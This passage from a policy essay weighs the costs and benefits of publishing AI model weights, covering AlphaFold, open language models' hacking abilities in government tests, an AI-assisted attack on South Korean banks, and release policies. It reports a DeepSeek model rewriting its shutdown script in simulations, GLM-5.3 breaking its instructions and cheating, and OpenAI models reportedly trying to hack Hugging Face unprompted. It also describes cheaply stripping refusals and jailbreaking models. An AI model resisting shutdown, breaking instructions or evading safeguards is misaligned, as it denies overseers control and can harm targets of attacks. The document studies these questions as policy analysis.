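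DeepMind's own risk assessment makes it unlikely that the company withheld the code for fear of biological weapons. Some people thought it had, and *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest so, but DeepMind never explicitly gave that reason, according to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an ASBMB opinion piece critical of the decision. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase risk compared with the best structure prediction tools already available. They reported that DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts over the course of the AlphaFold project, in fields from virology to national security.

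That is a claim about marginal risk, and the tools already available included AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had released and could no longer withdraw. The assessment also accompanied a hosted release, so DeepMind could block requests. It blocked a small number of viral sequences on the website, mainly to learn how such filters might work for more dangerous models.

### The missing viruses

DeepMind and its partner, the European Bioinformatics Institute, left viral proteins out of the public database for safety reasons, according to Hill and Stein. But DeepMind had also published the model, AlphaFold 2, which works well on many viral proteins, so anyone with a viral sequence and enough computing power could make the prediction themselves. By contrast, Evo 2's developers tried to remove the model's ability by leaving viruses out of its training data.

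Outside scientists have since filled the gap. *BFVD* (Kim, Levy Karin and colleagues, 2024) published 351,242 viral structures predicted with a tool based on AlphaFold 2. *Viro3D* (Litvin, Lytras and colleagues, 2025) added predicted structures for more than 85,000 proteins from over 4,400 viruses. Lytras and colleagues counted about 4.4 million viral predictions from such projects within a year. In February 2026 the official database began to include some of them (EMBL-EBI, *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*).

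The omission probably hindered honest researchers more than it hindered any attacker. Virologists who wanted to compare thousands of proteins waited more than three years for the first of these two collections, but an attacker interested in one protein could have run the model in 2021.

These projects also show that researchers can make more predictions with published weights than a website may allow. The AlphaFold 3 site has limited users to 20 predictions a day, according to ViralZone's *Virus structure predictions*. At that rate, one user would have needed 48 years to make Kim and colleagues' collection.

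### Effects on research

The database has had about 4.5 million users, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025). Hill and Stein studied whether it changed what scientists did by comparing two groups of proteins. In a well-studied collection of 570,000 proteins, about 8% already had a structure from experiments, so a prediction added little. The rest gained a predicted structure almost overnight. Hill and Stein counted the papers scientists published on each group from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers about the structures themselves.

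Before AlphaFold, the average solved protein had at least nine times as many papers as the average unsolved one. Nobody would expect the two groups to gain the same number of papers each year, so Hill and Stein compared their growth rates:

effect = (papers after ÷ papers before, for unsolved proteins) ÷ (papers after ÷ papers before, for solved proteins) − 1

For example, if papers on solved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100 a year and papers on unsolved proteins from 100 to 134, the effect would be 1.34 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or about 22%. Hill and Stein's estimates ranged from 16% to 25%, depending on how they counted papers that covered several proteins, and reached 35% to 40% by 2024. Papers on the two groups had grown at similar rates before 2021. When Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a fairly similar one had a structure, their estimates fell to between 7% and 17%.

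This is good evidence that scientists turned towards less familiar proteins. It doesn't show that they did more research overall, because some may have switched from studying more familiar ones.

Citations also cast doubt on the size of the effect. Papers on previously unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely than others to cite AlphaFold, as we would expect if it had prompted some of them. But if AlphaFold had increased work on unsolved proteins by 35%, about a quarter of the 2024 papers on them would have been due to it, and only about 2% of all the protein papers cited it that year. Either most scientists who benefited didn't cite it, which Hill and Stein consider possible, or something else also drew attention to these proteins.

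Laboratories kept solving structures by experiment at about the same rate as before. One reason is that predictions can be wrong and usually show a protein only in its default state. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place.

AlphaFold made some experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, researchers usually interpret their measurements by starting from a similar known structure, but an unfamiliar protein may not have one. By early 2024, researchers had started from an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the new structures with no close relative in the archive, compared with about 10% of the others. These figures cover only X-ray studies that used this method and reported their starting structure.

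Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found a much larger difference in experimental work. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 deposited structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. Google DeepMind supported the study, but Innovation Growth Lab, where both researchers work, says in *AI in science* that it kept full control of the analysis.

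Both findings could be true, because a large increase among a minority of researchers might barely change the total. But Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they can't rule out selection, meaning that the researchers who adopted AlphaFold were already doing well. Hill and Stein cite research showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Their comparison of proteins is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't depend on who chose to use AlphaFold.

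### Was it the database or the weights?

Neither study can show how much of the effect came from the weights. DeepMind released the code and the first predictions in the same month, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson combined citations to the method with citations to the database. Hill and Stein mainly measured the effect of having a prediction available to look up, because nearly all the proteins they compared were in the database by 2022.

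One of Hill and Stein's secondary tests comes closer to isolating the database's effect. DeepMind posted no predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, although people with the weights could try to make their own. Hill and Stein compared these short proteins with slightly longer ones and found that research on the longer ones grew much faster. But this test used less than 2% of the data, and its 2024 results were compatible with anything from a twofold to a 200-fold difference.

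Viral proteins might make a better comparison, because they were missing from the database but anyone could use the model to predict their structures. Hill and Stein excluded viral proteins from their main analysis.

Studies of collaboration suggest that the database and the model served different people. An exploratory study by Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego (2025), *The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures*, found that papers citing the database involved fewer institutions and had more applied themes. Running the model required some computing skill. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) estimated AlphaFold's effect on how often structural biologists worked with computer scientists, and found that the effect declined from 2022 to 2024. The study attributes the decline to simpler tools and better tutorials, which made a computing partner less necessary.

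For most biologists, a free database was probably enough. The weights mattered more to people who wanted structures DeepMind had not predicted, such as those of viral or newly discovered proteins. Bertoni and colleagues report that the database fell several years behind the main catalogue of protein sequences before an update in 2025. During that time, researchers with the weights could predict the structures of new proteins themselves.

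Like the Landsat study of gold discoveries, these studies compare having a resource with not having it. None of them tested what would have happened if DeepMind had charged for its predictions or required users to sign an agreement. Celera's restrictions on gene data reduced later research by 20% to 30%, so a similar loss is plausible here, but DeepMind might have chosen looser terms than Celera's.

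### How long the restrictions held

Academics had to wait six months for AlphaFold 3's weights. Companies still can't use them, but they can use similar open models from other groups, including Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix. By February 2026 such models had "come close to fully matching" AlphaFold 3's performance, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. One of them, Boltz-2 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could also predict how strongly a possible drug would stick to a protein.

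Boltz-2 came out in 2025, between eight and 20 months after AlphaFold 3. The first open re-creation took less time, since Boltz-2 followed an earlier version. DeepMind's restrictions therefore gave Isomorphic a lead of well under two years over what rivals could download for free.

Rivals could catch up partly because DeepMind had described AlphaFold 3 in detail in *Nature*, and because much of the data they needed was in the Protein Data Bank. Isomorphic has been more secretive about IsoDDE. The company says the model is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together, but its 27-page report explains little about how the model works. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who is developing open versions of AlphaFold at Columbia University, called the model a major advance but said, "we know nothing of the details."

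Outsiders disagree about how hard Isomorphic's system will be to match. Isomorphic has tried to get private structural data from drug companies. If the system's performance depends on such data, rivals will find it harder to match because they can't simply download the data. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data. He now leads a non-profit company that develops open models, so he has an interest in the answer.

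In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub released ESMFold2, an open model that it described as state of the art (Biohub, 2026), although outsiders can't run IsoDDE to compare the two. Randolph reported in August, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that DeepMind had broken up the team. The database and the AlphaFold 3 website stayed online. If DeepMind closed them, scientists could keep using their copies of AlphaFold 2, but those who relied on the website would need another model.

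In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and still described IsoDDE as proprietary. It also has agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions. Investors and partners are paying for staff and drug candidates as well as a secret model, so these sums don't measure the value of the secrecy alone. But they suggest why a company might stop giving such models away even if it sees little danger in them.

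### Misuse and the need for a laboratory

In May 2024, Griffin and colleagues knew of no credible report of anyone using, or trying to use, an AI model to design a more harmful pathogen or toxin. There appears to be no documented case of harmful use of AlphaFold since then either, although a failed or secret attempt with the downloaded weights could easily have gone unnoticed.

AlphaFold's limits are a better reason to expect little misuse. It predicts the shape of a protein from a sequence the user supplies. It does not design new proteins, although its success helped other researchers build models that do. Someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous would still need to know which protein to change and how, then make the virus and test it.

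Drug research gives some idea of how much work remains after a protein's shape is predicted. Hill and Stein found no increase, over the three years after the release, in experiments that test whether possible drugs stick to the newly revealed proteins, one of the first steps in finding a medicine. The estimate is imprecise and misses much of what companies do in private. But Hill and Stein suggest that scientists first have to learn what these proteins do and whether they matter in disease, which can't be learned from their shapes alone. An attacker would face similar obstacles, probably with less money and help.

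A general language model might remove some of these obstacles. Griffin and colleagues distinguish AlphaFold from such models partly because people need scientific expertise to use narrow biological tools effectively, whereas people worry that language models could supply some of that expertise. A language model might explain where to get materials or help a user work out why an experiment failed. Its output can also be used for some crimes, such as breaking into computer systems, without a laboratory. AlphaFold 2's apparently harmless record is therefore reassuring about other narrow models that depend on a laboratory, but much less reassuring about general ones.

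## Open language model weights in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, American companies have built products on open language models, government institutes have tested how well the models can hack, and at least one attacker has used some of these models against banks.

### Who uses open models

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open models. Airbnb told them it runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on US servers. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and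 neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, went further and built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post summarising part of the House report. The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Nobody knows how many other companies use Chinese models, because downloading weights leaves no contract or payment to count.

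Price is one attraction of open models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared the cost of running open and closed models on the same hacking exercises. On tasks that both models solved every time, Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for the older Opus 4.5.

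These are the developers' advertised prices for hosted access, so a customer could get most of the saving without downloading anything. With the weights, a company like Airbnb could pay a low price and still keep its customers' data in the United States. The prices may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and depend on state investment and subsidised computing power.

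None of these figures comes from a study that could separate the effect of openness from everything else that changed. Congress might unintentionally create a natural experiment. The committee chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, and if they succeed, researchers could compare contractors that lost the models with otherwise similar companies that kept them.

DoorDash's own estimate is probably the most informative for now. The company said that replacing one Chinese model, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. If so, most of these models are worth only a little more to DoorDash than their nearest substitutes. Those substitutes may well be other open models, though, so the estimate is better evidence of the value of any one model than of the value of having open models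 at all.

### Research that needs the weights

Outsiders can run tests on an open model that would require the developer's permission on a closed one. AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to weights. An evaluator can run an open model with no filters, or train it to misbehave and see how badly it behaves. To measure the full hacking ability of closed US models, British and American government testers needed versions with the safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can rehearse attacks on an open model with the tools that real attackers would use.

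This is a benefit of openness itself, but it mostly goes to a few specialists. Controlled access could provide much of it if developers agreed to give outsiders the weights under contract, but independent researchers would then depend on the companies they were examining.

James Landay of Stanford objected that weights without training data are only "open distribution". Moonshot's model Kimi K3 illustrates his objection. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, in this case supposedly those of Anthropic's Fable. People who download Kimi K3 can't settle the question by examining its weights, because the evidence is in training data that Moonshot has not published.

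Security reviewers have a similar problem. Researchers cited in the House report found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Testing revealed this, but without the training data it is hard to tell whether anyone intended it. This matters little to a company that only wants to summarise its support calls. The objection is strongest against claims that open weights make a model transparent.

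### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI published its first public estimate of the gap between open and closed models in July 2026. It matched the leading open models with closed models that had performed about equally well, then counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro trailed by four to seven months. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

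The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how software functions without seeing its source code. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with up to three years of it, 19 for someone with three to ten years and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

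In the second kind of test, a model had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The main test, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model for hacking even at release. So the published range of four to seven months fits the best open model, GLM-5.2, better than it fits V4-Pro.

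The range is approximate for other reasons too. The simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI considers them weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it had only a few networks. A model that stalls halfway through a network may lack hacking skill, or it may just be bad at long projects. The testers also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so those models probably looked slightly weaker than they are. The study covers only hacking, so it doesn't measure the gap in biology.

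Refusals hardly affected the results. V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, and the testers got round this by asking again.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI warned that its estimate might not hold for the newest closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever measured, and no open model had yet matched them.

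AISI tested Kimi K3 with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. It measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack, and the last stage gives the attacker full control of the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

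| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the best closed models. It finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that, once inside a network, it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without human help.

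The comparison makes Kimi K3 look less dangerous than it is in practice, because the testers had turned off the US models' safeguards and the public can't. With its safeguards on, the closed model that scored 76.2% would probably refuse to help a criminal. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, but it helped with attacks in the institutes' tests without objecting. An open model can therefore add risk while it is still well behind the frontier.

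The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so Moonshot could not have collected many good answers to them. This explanation depends on an unproven accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. If the explanation is right, a closed developer's safeguards also slow down rivals who copy its models, though Z.ai soon found another way to improve.

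Further training raised Z.ai's ExploitBench score to 54.4 with GLM-5.3, whose weights came out soon afterwards. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber operations so far. Twelve days later, Anthropic researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that the model, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months earlier, so even after the jump in April the gap was within AISI's range.

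The House committees described GLM-5.3 as "comparable" to Mythos Preview. That may be slightly too strong, since GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score was far below the 76.2% that the leading US models had reached. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from the idea that open ones are dangerous, but CAISI's assessment points in the same direction as Anthropic's. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a further test by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 carried out some multistage attacks and also broke its instructions.

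AISI calls the gap a preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic used it this way by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. This is good evidence that controlled access can help defenders a great deal. But defenders are worse off if a company hasn't selected them or if its filters block their requests. Hugging Face, for example, had to turn to GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach.

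### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before publishing the model's weights in August 2025. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this malicious fine-tuning.

For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them while it could browse the web. For hacking, they let it write and run code and trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. In both cases they used reinforcement learning or similar practice, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. They then compared the retrained model with other open and closed models.

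It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below OpenAI's "High" level for both dangers. OpenAI says this result contributed to its decision to release the weights, as did the finding that the model added little to what open models could already do in biology.

This was a better test than most developers have reported, because it estimated what a capable attacker could do with the model after release. It still can't show the true worst case, because someone else might have more time, better training tasks or methods that did not exist in 2025.

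The result also goes out of date, even though gpt-oss has not changed. In August 2025 the comparison was with o3. A year later people could download GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks. Developers deciding whether to release a model now can infer little from the finding that gpt-oss was safe enough to publish, so they need to test each new model.

Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, about $4,400 was enough to reduce GLM-5.3's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. An attacker may not need to spend even that, because Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. These success rates are compatible with the 95% refusal rate because a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still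 comply with a disguised one.

Z.ai had delayed the release of the weights by two weeks, partly to strengthen these protections. The delay gave its security partners some time with the model but doesn't seem to have produced lasting safeguards.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

The best-documented misuse so far began in late September 2026, when somebody used AI agents to break into South Korean financial companies. By 6 October, at least 68,000 people's data had reportedly been exposed at seven institutions, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). A week later the count was 16 companies and about 100,000 records, some with national registration numbers (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

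The American security company CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese program that searches for and exploits weaknesses with little human direction. It worked with two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3. The attacker also used a closed model, Grok 4.6, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*.

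CrowdStrike's findings show that criminals use open models in serious attacks, but not that they needed the weights to be open. DeepSeek and Z.ai also offer their models as hosted services, and published accounts of the findings do not establish which version the attacker used. If the attacker used the hosted version, the developers could have kept logs and closed the account, and the attack would be evidence of weak monitoring. If the attacker ran downloaded copies, the developers could not have noticed or stopped the attack.

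It is also unclear how much the models helped the attacker. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people hack easily "even without specialized skills", which would mean the models added a large risk. But the targets were poorly defended. Regulators reviewed 555 financial companies and found security deficiencies at 130 of them, so a skilled attacker might have succeeded at some of these banks without AI. To measure the added risk, investigators would need to know how skilled this attacker was and which steps the models carried out.

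Closed models cause incidents too. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's models had tried to hack into Hugging Face on their own. A count of known incidents would probably make open models look safer than they are, though, because misuse of downloaded weights leaves no logs for a host to find.

### Withdrawing a model

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The recall was about as complete as a recall can be, but it was also easy to reverse, and both models were back online on 1 July.

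Even so, withdrawing a hosted model does not take back what people have already learned from it. If Kratsios is right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, some of Fable's abilities were by then in a model that anyone could download.

No government could do the same to GLM-5.3. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on a US trade blacklist, but Americans can still download its models. A government can ban the use of a model, but to enforce the ban it has to find out who has the model. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that an AI model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". The public learned that Composer 2 was based on a Moonshot model only because an independent developer worked it out.

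The committee chairs compare this with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Models may be easier to replace than radio equipment, if DoorDash's experience is typical, but the chairs think they will be harder to trace. They therefore propose that companies keep a list of the models inside their products. This would help honest companies stop using a faulty model, but it would not stop someone like the attacker in South Korea.

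Developers can't fix an open model remotely. Tse and colleagues note that a corrected version helps only the users who choose to install it. When many products share one base model, they can all fail in the same way.

For many users, the fact that open weights cannot be recalled is a reason to choose them. AISI lists as one benefit that open weights give users a dependable base "that providers can't change or deprecate".

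### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The summary says the company will keep publishing weights, but that approval to host a model no longer counts as approval to release it. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that hosting and release now require separate decisions.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open models and the leading closed ones. The result puts the model in one of three tiers. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the tiers in detail.

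| Tier | Risk compared with other models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | DeepSeek may host the model and publish the weights |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards that preferably still work after release, tests without guardrails, and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
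| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless red-line analysis finds a safety margin and DeepSeek records it |

A red line is an outcome the company regards as unacceptable, and the margin is the distance between that outcome and the risk left after all precautions. So the policy doesn't forbid DeepSeek from publishing a frontier model, but it requires the company to write down why it thinks the model is safe enough. DeepSeek has not said how large the margin must be, and 程 considers how to measure it an open question.

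The people who decide all work for DeepSeek. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. But DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release, giving the test results and the reasons for the decision, so outsiders will at least be able to criticise it.

L1 is a rule about marginal risk, so it has the "boiling frog" problem. Before GLM-5.3 came out, a model that scored 50 on ExploitBench would have beaten Kimi K3's 32.2 and needed the committee's approval. Afterwards, it would have been below GLM-5.3's 54.4, and DeepSeek could have published it much more easily. DeepSeek uses more than one test, but the principle is the same. Whenever one developer publishes a more dangerous model, the standard for L1 falls for DeepSeek too. The policy partly guards against this by requiring staff to record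 each model's contribution to the accumulated risk as well as its marginal risk. It is less clear about what they must do if the total gets too high.

A model can also add risk by being cheaper to run, even if it is no more capable. On AISI's network attacks, a full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker with a small budget could use it against almost 40 times as many targets.

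Requiring tests of L2 models without guardrails is better than testing only the hosted version, because people who download a model get it without the host's filters. In Concordia AI's simulations of a DeepSeek model, published in November, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. As reported, however, the policy doesn't require DeepSeek to test a version retrained for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so its tests could miss abilities that an attacker might add.

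### Z.ai and Concordia's framework

Tse and colleagues proposed a somewhat different approach a month earlier, in the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. They would consider together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after someone has modified it, and how well society can withstand the harm. Whether the same weights are acceptable to release could then depend on whether most banks have repaired their systems.

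One proposal would set a lower threshold for calling an ability dangerous in an open model than in a hosted one, because a host's monitoring reduces the risk. An assessment would then rate the model green, yellow or red. Developers could publish a green model in full. A yellow model would need restrictions, such as a staged release or downloads for approved users only. A red model would stay unpublished until a new assessment cleared it.

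This framework has an advantage over DeepSeek's tiers, because a rival's reckless release doesn't automatically make the next one acceptable. But two careful people could apply it to the same model and disagree, since it gives no formula for combining the four judgements. Z.ai would also be judging its own models, which it has a commercial interest in publishing.

The framework and the policy also differ on loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. DeepSeek includes it, and Concordia's own finding about the shutdown script is at least some evidence for that choice, although a simulated test is very different from a real loss of control.

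Both documents are voluntary. DeepSeek's was two days old in early December and has not yet required the company to stop a release it wanted to make.

### The American and Chinese positions

American policymakers treat open weights as both a danger and a market to win. The House chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and some critical infrastructure, but their first group of recommendations is about building American open models to replace them. They found that the best American open model ranked tenth in a recent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. Those recommendations are close to what Microsoft, Nvidia and the other signatories of July's industry letter had asked for. Building American replacements doesn't settle what an American developer should do with an open model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, since attackers could download that model too.

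The chairs also blame closed American models for part of the problem. In September, three US security agencies said six leading Chinese developers had carried out industrial-scale distillation, probably with their government's knowledge. If so, keeping weights private protects a company's lead less than it might appear, and the gap AISI measured depends partly on how well hosts can detect such copying.

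The recommendations are not law, and the two chairs do not speak for the whole Congress or the administration. The June withdrawal, the government's strongest action against an AI model in 2026, applied to hosted models from an American company.

China's government has encouraged open release. Its State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described a strategy of cheap exports that would tie foreign users to Chinese technology. The House committees quote these statements as evidence of a plan to make other countries dependent. The statements are consistent with such a plan, but DeepSeek gives other reasons for openness, such as faster research and outside scrutiny, and a company can have both kinds of motive.

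Chinese developers and officials seem to be becoming more cautious. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, Airbnb could keep using the versions of Qwen it already has but would have to find its next model elsewhere.

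## How far the cases carry over to frontier weights

Publishing the weights of a frontier model resembles each of the eight earlier releases in some respects. How far the lessons apply depends on what people could have used instead, what else they needed to make use of the release, how bad misuse could be, and what the owner or a government could still do once it was out.

| Release | Next best access | Complements needed | Worst plausible harm | Documented misuse | Control kept | Time until others could match it |
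|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat images | Paid images | Computer, some training | Help in choosing a target | None found | New images only | Several years (Sentinel-2) |
| Accurate GPS signal | Weaker signal with local corrections | Receiver | Better-aimed weapons | None traced to the 2000 change | Signal could be degraded or blocked | None, with corrections |
| Human genome sequence | Celera's terms | Laboratory | Small | Disputes over credit and profit | None over copies | None (Celera's draft) |
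| Genetic study averages | Approved access | Target's DNA profile | Exposed diagnoses | None found | New files only | Unlikely without the same participants |
| Withdrawn research datasets | Approved access or other data | None for AOL's logs, computing power for images | Exposure, surveillance, abuse images | Yes | Official copies only | Short for web images, never for AOL's logs |
| Pathogen genomes and flu papers | Approved access | Laboratory, skill, DNA | Pandemic | None found | DNA orders, where screened | Two days for the coronavirus, unknown for the 1918 virus |
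| Nuclear science | Supply under contract | Reactor, fuel, engineers | Nuclear weapons | India's 1974 test, with equipment and training | Equipment and materials | Four years to the first Soviet bomb, with spies |
| AlphaFold | Website or database | Laboratory, expertise | Help with a pathogen or toxin | None found | Website only | Under two years for AlphaFold 3 |
| Open language model weights | Cheap hosted access | Computing power, often rented | Major cyberattack, perhaps help with a pathogen | Bank attacks, possibly through hosted copies | None over copies | Four to seven months for hacking |

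In the flu and nuclear cases the worst possible harm was enormous, but a misuser also needed a laboratory or a supply of plutonium. Misusing AOL's search logs took no equipment, and reporters soon identified a user, but each disclosure harmed only one person. A strong open model could be both easy to use and capable of very large harm, a combination that none of the eight earlier releases had. But rivals can match a frontier model within months, which limits how much harm a developer can prevent by holding it back.

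### What open weights add to hosted access

Cheaper Landsat images brought in researchers from poorer countries and lower-ranked universities, and open weights probably widen access too. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, points out that most governments, universities and startups can't build frontier models and can't depend entirely on expensive proprietary ones. But instead of downloading a model, people may be able to use a hosted service for a few cents a task, whereas the alternative to a Landsat image in the 1980s cost $4,400.

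For someone with little money, the hosted service may even be easier to use than the downloaded weights. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights require at least ten processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the technology around them. A country that adopts a free model to become more independent could therefore come to depend on whoever sells it the computing power.

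Cheap hosting is partly a result of openness, though. Many companies can host the same open model and compete on price, while the developer of a closed model decides who may host it. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a 2026 post on the biology blog bede.im, describes a small test of this. A molecular biologist asked several models how a laboratory method removes human cells from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The biologist scored Opus 5's answer, which cost $2.15, at 75%, and a DeepSeek model's answer, which cost five cents, at 85%.

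The test had only one question, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers, so the scores don't show which model is better at biology. The DeepSeek answer came from a hosted copy, though, so the test does show how a researcher can benefit from open weights without downloading them. A fair comparison would therefore be with the hosted services that would exist if nobody published weights. Those would probably be more expensive and more restrictive, but nobody knows by how much.

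Downloading weights also gives users privacy and the freedom to modify the model, which cheap hosting can't fully provide. Some hosts sell fine-tuning, but they decide which changes to allow. Users can also run downloaded weights where the internet is unreliable, as Tse and colleagues point out. Fewer people need to inspect a model's internals, and controlled access could serve most of them.

Independence from the supplier is the hardest benefit of open weights to reproduce through hosted access, because a host can always end a contract or be ordered to by a government. After the US government's action against Anthropic's models in June, a Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as free of export-control risk, according to Lawfare. The American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open weights so that they could "control their fate". Both companies had a commercial interest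 in raising the worry, but it is not new. Europe built Galileo even though GPS was free and accurate, so some users will evidently pay a great deal for a service that no foreign government can switch off.

### When publication helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research that could be misused helps attackers more than defenders. They leave out every other benefit of openness, so their answer is only one consideration in deciding whether to publish.

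A publication helps an attacker who can use the knowledge but could not have got it otherwise. A world-class laboratory may already know what a paper contains, and a complete beginner may not understand it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range of ability between them the "Goldilocks zone". A new scientific idea mostly helps experts who nearly had it themselves, while weights help people who could not afford to train a model. Running a downloaded model takes much less skill than acting on the Smyth Report or the bird flu papers did, so many more people fall within the zone for weights.

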